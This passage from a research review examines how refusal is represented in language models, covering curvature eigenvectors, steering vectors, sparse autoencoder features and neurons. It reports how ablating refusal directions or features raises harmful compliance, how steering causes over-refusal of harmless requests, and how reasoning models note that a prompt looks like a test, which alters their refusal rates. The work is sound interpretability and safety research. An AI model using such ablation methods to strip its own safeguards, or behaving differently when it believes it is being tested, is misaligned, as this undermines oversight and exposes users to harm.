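A single direction, however it was found, had little effect on the two largest models. Removing up to ten random directions from either model caused no loss of refusal, so the eigenvectors' effect doesn't come from general disturbance. In the smallest model, however, removing random directions raised harmful compliance from 22% to 45%. The 8B model kept its general knowledge score, but the 14B model's score fell for reasons Winninger couldn't explain.

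The first eigenvector was the most important, and removing the others without it was much less effective. But in the 8B model, removing the first alone raised compliance only to 20%, compared with 73% for all five. The effects clearly aren't additive. A threshold would explain this, with the directions contributing separately to one decision. Suppose three directions contribute 4, 1 and 1 units to a refusal signal, and the model refuses if the total is above 1.5. Removing the strongest leaves 2 units, and removing the two weaker ones leaves 4, so the model refuses in both cases. It complies only if the strongest and at least one of the others are removed.

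In Qwen3 8B, adding the first eigenvector induced refusals of harmless requests. Adding the second did so for some requests but soon made the model produce garbled text. The third and fourth had no clear effect, and the fifth induced no refusals at any strength. So at most one of the five passes the sufficiency test cleanly, even though removing the others helps to eliminate refusal.

Some of the later eigenvectors may have little to do with refusal. Winninger started M from a mixture of a linear classifier's direction and the activations' directions of greatest variance, to give the procedure more than one direction to work with. Each update kept part of the previous M, so traces of that starting point could remain. The Qwen3 models also reason at length before they answer, but the activations came from the end of the prompt, so a direction that matters after the reasoning could be missing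 from M.

Winninger considers measurement the study's main problem. Two language models graded the replies, one more strictly than the other, and changing a grader's instructions could change its scores. The large differences in the table should remain if the grader or its instructions change, but the small ones may not.

### Curvature in activation space

Adding r treats a step of a given length as equally disruptive in every direction. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, replaced ordinary length with a measure of how far the step changes the model's predictions. Let J describe how the network's final activation responds to a small change in an earlier activation h, and let C be the covariance of the output vectors w_y under the model's current predictions. Then

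F_h = Jᵀ C J

is the Fisher matrix carried back to the earlier layer, and a small step δ changes the predicted probabilities by a KL divergence of about ½ δᵀF_h δ. It is also the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix with respect to h.

This matrix is closely related to K-FAC's gradient covariance, G. For next-token prediction alone, F_h is the average of ggᵀ over the model's possible next tokens in one context, where g is the gradient at h. G averages the same quantity over a whole body of text, so FishBack keeps prompt-specific information that G loses.

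To steer, the method also needs a vector q that gives the rate at which the target concept changes with h. Among all steps that change the concept by the same amount, the least disruptive one points along F_h⁻¹q. Suppose F_h has curvature 100 along one axis and 1 along the other, and q = (1, 1). A step along q that changes the concept by one unit is (0.5, 0.5), with a disruption of 12.6. The step along F_h⁻¹q that produces the same change is about (0.01, 0.99), with a disruption of 0.5.

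The best steering direction is therefore not usually an eigenvector of the curvature, and it tends to have only a small component along the most sharply curved eigenvectors. Curvature determines how heavily each direction is penalised, while the concept comes entirely from q, and so from labelled examples. Curvature and labelled examples play the same roles in Bach and colleagues' repair of fine-tuned weights.

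Wang and colleagues tested three grammatical changes, such as from "run" to "runs". They compared methods when each changed the target by the same amount, and measured the unintended change in the probabilities of other words. Using ordinary length instead of F_h made the median unintended change 1.30 times as large in GPT-2 Small. In the early and middle layers of the larger models, it was 1.79 times as large in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 times as large in Qwen3-8B. F_h had no significant advantage in the deepest layers tested in these two models.

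FishBack reports no results on refusal, and applying it to refusal would take some care because a word pair such as "run" and "runs" defines a change in a single prediction, while refusal extends over a whole reply. If a researcher defined q by the first token, the method might find an efficient way to make the model say "I" or "Sorry" without making it refuse.

*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) uses curvature earlier, when deciding how much weight to give each example. A difference of means weights all examples equally, although some express the concept much better than others. The paper instead weights each example at each layer using influence functions, which estimate how training on one example would change a chosen output. The estimate multiplies the example's gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix, which the paper approximates with EK-FAC from 100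 Wikipedia extracts. Examples score highly if training on them would strengthen the concept without changing much else.

The influence weights were applied to two existing methods, LinEAS and AcT, which both rescale and shift each coordinate of the activations. In LinEAS, which fits all layers together, replacing equal weights with influence weights reduced the share of toxic continuations from 9.5% to 1.8% in Gemma-2-2B and from 10.1% to 5.2% in Llama-3.2-3B. General knowledge scores were unchanged in both models. In AcT, which fits each layer separately, the same change reduced toxicity in Llama from 25.7% to 17.7%, but it also reduced the knowledge score from 51.7% to 27.6%, close to what guessing would score.

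These comparisons show that choosing examples can help, but not how much curvature contributes to the choice. Ranking the examples by a simple projection of their activations gave a noticeably different order from ranking them by influence score (a correlation of 0.32), which suggests that the influence scores contain other information. A fairer test would steer with weights from that simpler ranking.

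Dixon and colleagues tested toxicity, truthfulness and everyday objects, but not refusal. Less toxic text isn't evidence of more refusals, since a model can continue a prompt politely without declining anything. Their method would be easy to apply to harmful prompts, and it might reduce the influence of examples that differ from harmless ones only in topic. But it would still produce a steering map from labelled data, and it doesn't test whether any single curvature eigenvector corresponds to refusal.

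### What a successful steering vector shows

All of these methods rely to some extent on the idea that a direction in activation space represents a concept, and that the length of a vector in that direction gives the concept's strength. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives two counterexamples in common language models. In one experiment, adding the same vector at different strengths steered a model towards four different tasks. In the other, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

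Hewitt found these vectors by using gradient descent to produce the unusual behaviour, and sees no reason to call a difference of means or a sparse autoencoder feature more natural. Hewitt challenges anyone who considers the optimised vectors artificial, and the others closer to something the model really uses, to define that distinction.

It seems fair to ask for such a definition, but the experiments prove only that vectors like these exist, not that the refusal direction is one of them. Its effect in 13 models would be a strange coincidence if it had nothing to do with how they refuse. The objection is more serious for directions found by optimisation, including the cones. Wollschläger and colleagues trained their vectors so that combinations of them would also control refusal. The combinations' success is therefore partly a result of that training, so it isn't independent evidence that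 the model combines refusal features by addition.

The sufficiency test should cover a range of steering strengths. A vector is a poor candidate for a refusal feature if it induces refusal at one strength but garbled text or some other behaviour at another, as Winninger's second eigenvector did.

Steering that lowers harmful compliance can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Chowdhury and colleagues computed the average shift in activations caused by each part of their fictional framing, then reversed that shift at the start of the reply. Reversing the scenario's shift lowered harmful compliance by 54.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 71.7 points in Gemma-2-9B, in prompts that didn't also assign the model a persona. But edits of this kind raised refusals of the matching harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

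For Gemma, that is more than the average rise in refusals of harmful requests, which was 74.6 points without a persona and 79.9 points with one. The edit evidently made the model decline whatever it was asked. Any added vector carries this risk because it acts whether or not the model has recognised harm in the prompt. The size of the side effect is less certain because nobody independently checked the harmless requests, and at least one of the more than 500 written for one benchmark was actually harmful.

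## What do sparse features reveal about refusal?

A steering direction combines everything that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. To find out what it consists of, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. An SAE is a fairer comparison for a curvature eigenbasis than steering is, because training it requires no labels for harm. Unlike eigenbasis directions, SAE directions don't have to be orthogonal.

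### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes an activation x with d entries and computes n strengths, where n is larger than d. It then rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and researchers call these directions SAE features, although it takes further tests to show that the model uses them. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise the average of

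‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the entries of z, driving most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of W_dec usually have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking z and lengthening the columns. Some SAEs enforce sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026, *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*).

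In the earlier example, the two features are f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). When only f₂ is active, with a strength of 1, its coordinates in the eigenbasis are 0.89 and −0.45, whose absolute values sum to 1.34. A dictionary that contains f₂ needs only a single entry of 1. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the true features than for the eigenvectors, although both rebuild the activation perfectly.

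A dictionary can also hold five features in two dimensions, which an eigenbasis can't. If the five are evenly spaced around a circle, each has a projection of 0.31 onto its neighbours, so the encoder needs a threshold of at least 0.31 to keep neighbours from registering. But with that threshold, the encoder also misses any feature whose strength is below 0.31.

The sparsity penalty can also merge features. If f₁ and f₂ were always active together at a strength of 1 each, a single column along their sum could replace both at a strength of 1.79, which is penalised less than their total of 2. Recognising harm and declining usually occur together, so an SAE might learn one feature for both.

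### Harm features and refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that SAE features separate harm from refusal to some extent. They studied the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they selected features that were aligned with the refusal direction and had a large estimated effect on the first word of the reply. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. The researchers took these to represent refusal and the category-specific features to represent harm.

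Reversing the harm features reduced the activation of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while reversing much larger sets of random features reduced it by 5% and 19%. This agrees with the order that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude, from particular dangers to refusal. The names "harm" and "refusal" are less certain, because a feature that responds to harm of any kind would also appear in all seven categories, so Yeo and colleagues would have counted it as a refusal feature.

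They also have evidence that doesn't depend on editing activations. When disguising a harmful request got it past the model's refusal, the refusal features were 73% less active than for the plain request in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama. When the disguise failed, they were only 18% and 10% less active.

A test with classifiers supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish plain harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them to disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. They counted "harmless" as the correct label, even though the requests were harmful, because the model hadn't refused. In Llama, a classifier that used only the refusal features gave this label to 66% of the disguised requests, while one that used the full activations gave it to 3%. So the refusal features are better at predicting what the model will do. The full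 activations still show that the request is harmful, so they would be better for detecting harm.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 types of refusal, including non-safety refusals, such as those of requests that are incomplete or that the model lacks the means to carry out. The directions for different types typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. The types shared a small core of SAE features and differed in a longer tail, which included features for curt replies such as "I don't understand" and for legal disclaimers. Some core features got a label about harm from one data set and a label about the model's limitations from another. This fits the overlap that Son and colleagues found between safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge.

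### Removing features, and the features that take over

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, tested whether models depend on such features. Using 861 harmful requests, they searched Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-IT for sets of SAE features whose removal changes a refusal into a harmful answer. They started with features aligned with the refusal direction and kept those that affected the probability of "I" as the first word.

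Intact Gemma answered 4 of the requests and intact Llama answered 71. With the selected features removed, Gemma answered 33% and Llama 70%. Removing the same number of random active features produced 5 harmful answers in Gemma and none in Llama, so the choice of features matters. Over all requests, the search selected 2,538 distinct features in Gemma and 110 in Llama.

Some of these features had labels related to harm or violence, but most labels concerned programming and punctuation. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the labels may come from unsuitable text, or that the features represent general grammar. The search method may also be responsible, because selecting features by their effect on "I" favours those that control how a sentence begins. For Llama, three annotators read the descriptions and example texts of a sample of features and chose matching categories of harm. Their choices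 agreed with the categories that activated the features only 13.4% of the time. The annotators could choose several of five categories, which makes agreement harder, but the figure is still very low for features that are supposed to be readable.

Many of the selected features were inactive on the requests they were selected for (77 of the 110 in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma). When these features were left out of the ablation, the number of harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Ablating a feature that stays inactive has no effect, so removing the active features must have switched on dormant ones, which then kept the refusal going. This is the problem with necessity tests described earlier, and it affected a large share of the requests.

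It is less clear what these backup features do. In Llama, 74% of them became active on formatting tokens, almost always the marker that begins every text. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the first token can't depend on the request, and the features active there can't be detecting harm a second time. Yeo and colleagues had excluded this token from their own analysis because its activations are abnormally large. Perhaps the ablation disturbed a token that later positions rely on regardless of the request.

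The backup features can still push a model towards refusing. When Prakash and colleagues amplified them at the first token in Gemma and asked about the benefits of meditation, its response called meditation "potentially harmful". At higher strengths, the model declined to answer. The features' activity was more spread out across tokens in Gemma, with only 16% of it at the first token.

The researchers then looked for further features using a model of how pairs of features interact. In Llama, removing only these additional features was enough to stop refusal for 330 of the 372 requests. The additional features seem to belong to the same pathway as the original ones, because removing them also switched off some of the original features and reduced the activation of the others by 81%. In Gemma, removing only the additional features stopped refusal for just 8 requests.

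### A feature that writes the opening word

The refusal feature that is easiest to interpret so far comes from a model declining questions it can't answer, and the feature may be unrelated to harmful requests. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied Qwen3-1.7B, which either refuses such questions or makes up an answer. The model's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

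Kazei trained a linear classifier on activations from before the reply to predict whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. Kazei then decomposed the classifier's direction using an SAE with 32,768 features, 50 of them active at a time. Several features were associated with refusal, including ones for hedging, official language and apology. Only feature 2191 ranked in the top eight on all three of Kazei's measures. It most strongly promotes versions of the word "as" in English and Chinese. It was active before every refusal, but also before 49% of wrong answers.

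Kazei then took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added the feature's direction to the activation just before the reply. In all 30 cases, the most probable first word became one that opens a refusal. This is a good result for the interpretability test, since the words the feature promotes correctly predicted the effect of adding it.

The apology feature shows why this check is necessary. It was active before 97% of refusals, so a label based on its activations would have made it look just as important. But the model's refusals didn't contain apologies, and adding the feature's direction never made a reply open with one. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak et al., 2024) cites earlier work which also found that descriptions of when a feature is active often fail to predict what steering with it does.

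However, feature 2191 controls much less than refusal as a whole. Only about a third of the replies with a changed opening went on to refuse. The rest began with something like "As of 2024" and then answered. Writing the opening into the reply without changing the activations produced about the same share of refusals, so the feature's effect seems to come entirely from the first word. Pushing the activations the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers, so the opening matters for both producing and preventing refusals.

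The feature also had a cosine of at most 0.25 with the classifier's direction, so it accounts for at most about 6% of that direction's squared length. The rest helps to predict refusals, but no one has shown what it does. The SAE therefore found a readable feature for the final step, where the model chooses a word, but did not explain the decision to refuse. Kazei did not test whether refusals of harmful requests use the same feature.

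### What it costs to amplify refusal

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether amplifying a refusal feature could make a model safer. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and collected the features that were active while the model refused one dangerous request. After testing these features on other requests, they chose the one that increased refusals most consistently and held it at a high value throughout each conversation. The table compares two amplification strengths with a simpler approach, a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety.

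| Measure | Intact model | Lower strength | Higher strength | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

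At the lower strength, refusals of harmful requests in WildGuard rose by 32 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 35. At the higher strength, the model also lost three quarters of its margin over guessing on MMLU. The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain that loss. The model got more answers wrong and chose option C unusually often. Similarly, in Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmful requests in WildGuard rose from 59.8% to 80.0% while MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

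Amplifying the refusal feature lowered the model's scores, but so did amplifying a feature for Western philosophy, in some cases by more. The damage may therefore come mostly from holding a feature at a high value on every prompt, including prompts where it would normally be inactive, rather than from refusal being deeply entangled with general ability. This is a reason to test a feature by removing it as well as by amplifying it.

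Combining features doesn't avoid the problem. Joad and colleagues steered with the average direction of the ten features most associated with each type of refusal. They balanced their test set between requests the unsteered model had judged correctly and incorrectly, so it initially refused half of the harmless requests and half of those it should refuse. At the strongest setting, Llama refused a larger share of harmless requests than of requests it should refuse for 10 of the 11 types. With the features for refusing to assist with crimes, it refused 98% of the harmless requests and only 59% of those it should refuse. Random features had much weaker effects, so the selected features do influence refusal, but not selectively.

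Some experiments aren't designed to detect this. A case study in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) aims to make Qwen3 refuse whether or not the request is harmful, so it counts refusals of harmless requests as successes.

Because SAE directions overlap, steering with one feature also affects its neighbours. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to amplify a feature to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with many close neighbours tended to need less amplification, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suggest that neighbours related to the same behaviour add to the effect. If they are right, a successful steering experiment is evidence about a group of features rather than the single feature the experimenter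 chose.

In Llama, all 300 features that Khan and colleagues tested raised refusals by 10 points at some strength. Some success was expected, because they had selected features that were more active on safety-related prompts and that changed the model's output. But they report no comparison with random directions, and a model seems unlikely to have 300 separate refusal features in one layer. This sufficiency test is so lenient that passing it is weak evidence of what a feature represents.

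### Limits of the dictionary

SAE features also depend on the training run. Prakash and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. They recommend repeating their search with several SAEs. Until someone does so, the figure of 2,538 for Gemma reflects the particular SAE used as much as the model.

These figures depend on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as matched if its cosine similarity with some direction in the other dictionary is above 0.7. Its stricter measure also requires the encoders to match. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the fact that the encoder and decoder can point in different directions, and reports that aligning them makes the dictionaries more similar.

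A missing feature may not mean that the new SAE has lost the information. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) distinguishes a direction that is absent from a new dictionary from one that the dictionary expresses with different features, and finds that subspaces can recur when individual features don't. Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues behave similarly. One advantage of the eigenbasis is that the same A and G always give the same eigenvectors, unless eigenvalues are tied. The paper also cites evidence that automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions even for random features, so a readable label is weak evidence that a feature would appear again.

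Reconstruction error is another limit. Kazei's SAE explained only half of the variance in the activations it decomposed. Removing a feature leaves the unexplained part in place, and Prakash and colleagues explicitly add it back. This helps avoid unrelated damage, but it also preserves any refusal signal in that part. Suppose the signal has a strength of 10, the SAE's features capture 6, and the model refuses whenever the signal is above 3. Removing every relevant feature leaves 4, so the model still refuses. Some of Gemma's resistance to ablation could come from this error rather than from backup features.

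The SAEs that Kazei and Yeo and colleagues used also came from base models, which have had no safety training. Yeo and colleagues found that theirs transferred reasonably well to the chat models, but they would prefer SAEs trained on chat activations. Their preference seems right, because Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in sets fitted only to pretraining text.

Dead features, which never activate on any input, matter less for language models than one might fear. With identical settings, Simon and colleagues found almost none in GPT-2 but 72% in AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. The main cause was a large mean activation μ. Before the nonlinearity, and with the biases still at zero, a feature with encoder direction w receives

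w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

The first part is the same for every input, so if it is negative enough, no input can activate the feature. The share of features that begin training dead in this way is about Φ(−C/γ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, γ is the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations, and C is about 4.3 for 100,000 samples. The share is almost zero when γ = 1 and about 39% when γ = 15. Subtracting the mean from the activations solves the problem.

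In a few layers, mainly of protein and genomic models, some features stayed dead after this correction. A few principal components held most of the variance in those layers, so most features never ranked among the k largest. Whitening the activations, which evens out the variance, fixed these cases too. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tried, so dead features probably aren't what makes refusal hard to isolate.

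### Neurons that write in two directions

Entanglement also appears in the model's own neurons, which don't depend on training an SAE. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models that sometimes write, before answering, that a prompt looks like a test. They looked for the MLP neurons whose activations differed most between these sentences and the rest of the reasoning. Without intervention, between 12.6% and 51.8% of replies mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. When the researchers held 5,000 of these neurons at their average activation in the rest of the reasoning, that share fell to at most 1.4%.

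Refusals also became less common in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, even on questions where its reasoning never mentioned a test. On those questions, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing the same number of random neurons left it at 54.5%. This suggests that the drop isn't explained only by the model being more careful when it has just written that it is being tested.

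Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. The test-related neurons were more likely than random neurons to have a vector strongly aligned with a refusal direction. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the intervention but left the part of the neurons' output along the refusal direction unchanged. Mentions of tests stayed rare, and 48% to 57% of the lost refusals returned. They estimate that the missing text about tests explains only 4% to 10% of the loss. The remaining 39% to 47% may come from an awareness of being tested that the model doesn't put into words, or from other internal changes.

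This kind of entanglement limits what an experimenter can achieve by selecting whole units. For example, if a neuron writes 0.8t + 0.6r, where t promotes talk of tests and r promotes refusal, switching the neuron off removes both. Subtracting only the 0.8t leaves the refusal signal intact, so the two functions can be separated as directions even though they share a neuron.

The evidence comes from one model. The interventions changed thousands of neurons at once, so they don't show how much any single neuron contributes to refusal. The overlap is also uneven. When Feng and colleagues fixed only the 1,000 neurons most closely tied to talk of tests, such talk fell sharply but the refusal rate hardly changed.

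## How do the methods compare on the same tests?

Most studies of refusal use their own models, prompts and graders, so a harmful compliance rate of 70% in one can't be compared with 40% in another. A few benchmarks run several methods under one protocol. None of those below includes K-FAC eigenvectors, but they show how the alternatives compare and the results an eigenbasis would have to beat.

### Steering towards everyday concepts

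Wu and colleagues introduced the best-known of these, AxBench, in 2025. It tests detection (telling whether a text contains a concept) and steering (making a model bring the concept into its reply to an unrelated instruction). A language model rates each steered reply 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the overall score 0, so a vector that produces garbled text can't score well.

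Prompting steered best on AxBench, followed by fine-tuning. Difference of means was among the best methods for detection, and SAEs did poorly at both tasks. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this result was partly unfair to SAEs because it relied on feature labels written by a language model. They instead labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts. For example, they gave a feature the tag "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and seldom in others. With the 50 best matches, SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B came close to LoRA fine-tuning on several of the sites, though prompting was still better.

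When Jørgensen and Hansen tested random features with their existing labels, the scores were close to those of Wu and colleagues, so the improvement seems to come from choosing and labelling the features better. But keeping the 50 best matches favours concepts that the SAE represents well, and a safety researcher has to work with refusal whether or not the SAE has a good feature for it.

They also used each feature's effect on the model's output to select features, but leaving this out made only a modest difference. Features chosen by what activates them usually had the expected effect when amplified, unlike the apology feature in Kazei's study. It would be fair to likewise compute an eigenbasis without labels and then use labelled prompts to choose among its directions.

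### Steering refusal

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on refusal. The study measured how far each method suppressed refusals of harmful requests, then divided this by the typical change in the model's other behaviour, such as its biases, honesty and reasoning. In the table, a higher ratio means a more selective edit, and a ratio near zero means refusals hardly changed.

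| Method | Source of the direction | Edit | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Difference of means | Set to its harmless level | 5.96 | 7.91 | 9.68 |
| DIM | Difference of means | Removed | – | 6.70 | 4.62 |
| CAA | Difference of means, from multiple-choice prompts | Multiple added | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| PCA | Top principal component | Multiple added | −0.25 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
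| LAT | Top principal component of differences between random pairs | Multiple added | −0.73 | −0.29 | 0.31 |

The two methods with far higher ratios than principal components both use a difference of means, but they also edit the activations differently from the other methods. CAA uses a difference of means too, and its ratios are about as low as those for principal components. The type of edit may therefore explain more of the gap than the source of the direction. In the forum post by Arditi's group, the first principal component was identical to the difference of means after a certain layer. Removing both directions in the same way would be a fairer test of whether eigenvectors of a covariance matrix can control refusal.

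The side effects also indicate how selective the steering is. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 percentage points on average, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. But suppressing refusal often made models more sycophantic and lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26%. This drop was severe in Llama but negligible in Qwen. Multiple-choice knowledge tests, which many refusal studies use to measure utility, would not detect most of this damage.

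Siu and colleagues didn't test the opposite edit, because earlier work had found that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse everything.

### Benchmarks with known features

*SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs on tasks that include unlearning, removing spurious correlations and sparse probing. Sparse probing trains a classifier on only a few SAE features to predict an attribute of a text, such as its language (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). High accuracy means a few features capture the attribute. An eigenbasis could be tested similarly by counting how many eigenvectors a classifier needs to predict whether the model will refuse.

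Such tests are only proxies, since nobody knows a language model's true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, say that benchmarks on real models are too noisy to tell better SAE designs from worse ones. They generated artificial activations from known features, some of them correlated, with more features than dimensions. One type of SAE reconstructed these activations more accurately by exploiting the noise from superposition, without learning the true features. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence of interpretability, especially for a complete eigenbasis, which reconstructs every activation perfectly whatever its directions mean.

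Artificial data of this kind would be an easy first test for the eigenvectors of A. Testing G too would require a network that takes the features as input, since there are no gradients without one.

### Single neurons as a baseline

The model's own neurons are another basis that takes no training to find. Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic compared them with trained tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They chose neurons by what activates each one and what it contributes to the output, without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

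The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), explains that this might work because a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a simple output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

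Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether written descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge given only the description could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because a vague description of the topic may be enough. In a harder test, some new passages written from the description activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. This is better evidence that the description is right, although the experiment wasn't about refusal.

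If neurons are this readable, K-FAC may make the MLP matrix W₂ harder to interpret. The inputs to W₂ are the neurons' activations, so the eigenvectors of its activation covariance are mixtures of neurons. Suppose two neurons' activations each have a mean square of 1, and their average product is 0.01. The eigenvectors are the neurons' normalised sum and difference, which mix the two equally even though they are almost uncorrelated. Any test of whether curvature components are interpretable should therefore compare them with single neurons.

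### The five tests, method by method

The table below applies the five tests of isolation to refusal, using evidence from all the studies so far. "Activation-covariance directions" includes principal components and ActSVD's directions.

| Method | Necessity | Sufficiency | Selectivity | Interpretability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC eigenvectors | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
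| Activation-covariance directions | Mixed | Untested | Mixed | Untested | Untested |
| Refusal directions | Mixed | Supported | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| SAE features | Mixed | Supported | Contradicted | Mixed | Mixed |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. K-FAC eigenvectors have been used in language models, but for work on memorisation and model editing, and Mayner's test used K-FAC only to group components that came from another method. Neither that work nor Mayner's test shows whether removing an eigenvector changes refusals. For activation covariances, both "mixed" entries are based mainly on ActSVD, which broke refusal fairly selectively when Wei and colleagues first subtracted the directions that ordinary replies need, but ruined the model when they didn't.

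Refusal directions are rated "mixed" for necessity because removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal in many models but not in the larger Qwen3 models. They are also rated "mixed" for stability because the direction for privacy differed from those for other categories of harm. The test behind the two "supported" ratings is lenient, since many different vectors can induce refusals at some strength.

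The selectivity entry for SAE features is "contradicted" because amplifying them in experiments caused over-refusal and lowered general scores. The selectivity test is about removing features, for which there is less evidence, so this entry could change. The stability entry is "mixed" because individual SAE features often fail to recur when researchers train a second dictionary, but the subspaces they span can recur.

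### Contrasting two covariances

Ordinary eigenvectors show which directions are large in one set of data. To find directions that are large for refusals and small for everything else, a researcher could compute one activation covariance on refused harmful requests, A_safe, and another on closely matched harmless requests, A_util, and then solve

A_safe v = κ A_util v.

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. Each solution v comes with a ratio

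κ = vᵀA_safe v / vᵀA_util v,

which is how many times larger the mean square along v is on the refused requests. ActSVD's subtraction step has a similar aim but computes no such ratio.

The two features from the earlier example, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), show what this can recover. Let f₁ be something useful and f₂ a refusal feature, with uncorrelated strengths. On safety data both have a mean square of 1. On utility data f₁ still has 1, but f₂ has only 0.01. Then

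A_safe = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ

A_util = f₁f₁ᵀ + 0.01 f₂f₂ᵀ.

The first solution is v₁ = (1, −0.75), with κ = 1, and the second is v₂ = (0, 1.25), with κ = 100. The second can be checked directly, since A_safe v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) is 100 times A_util v₂ = (0.006, 0.008). Because v₂·f₁ = 0 and v₂·f₂ = 1, the dot product with v₂ gives the strength of f₂ and is unaffected by f₁. The ordinary eigenvectors of A_safe respond to both features.

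v₂ is a direction for reading f₂, and it isn't f₂ itself. Multiplying by the covariance gives the feature's own direction, because A_safe v₂ = f₂. An edit needs both vectors:

h → h − (v₂·h) f₂.

This removes f₂ completely and leaves f₁ unchanged, whereas ordinary ablation along f₂ would also remove 36% of f₁'s squared length. Like the ratio of curvatures, κ doesn't depend on the network's units.

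The recovery is exact only if the features' strengths are uncorrelated in both data sets, but a strong contrast makes it fairly robust to correlation. If the average of α₁α₂ on safety data rises to 0.5, the second solution still responds to f₂ about 200 times as strongly as to f₁. With a weaker contrast, where f₂ has a mean square of 0.5 on utility data, the factor is only 2.7. Superposition is a more basic limit, because in 4,096 dimensions a reading direction can have zero response to at most 4,095 other linearly independent features.

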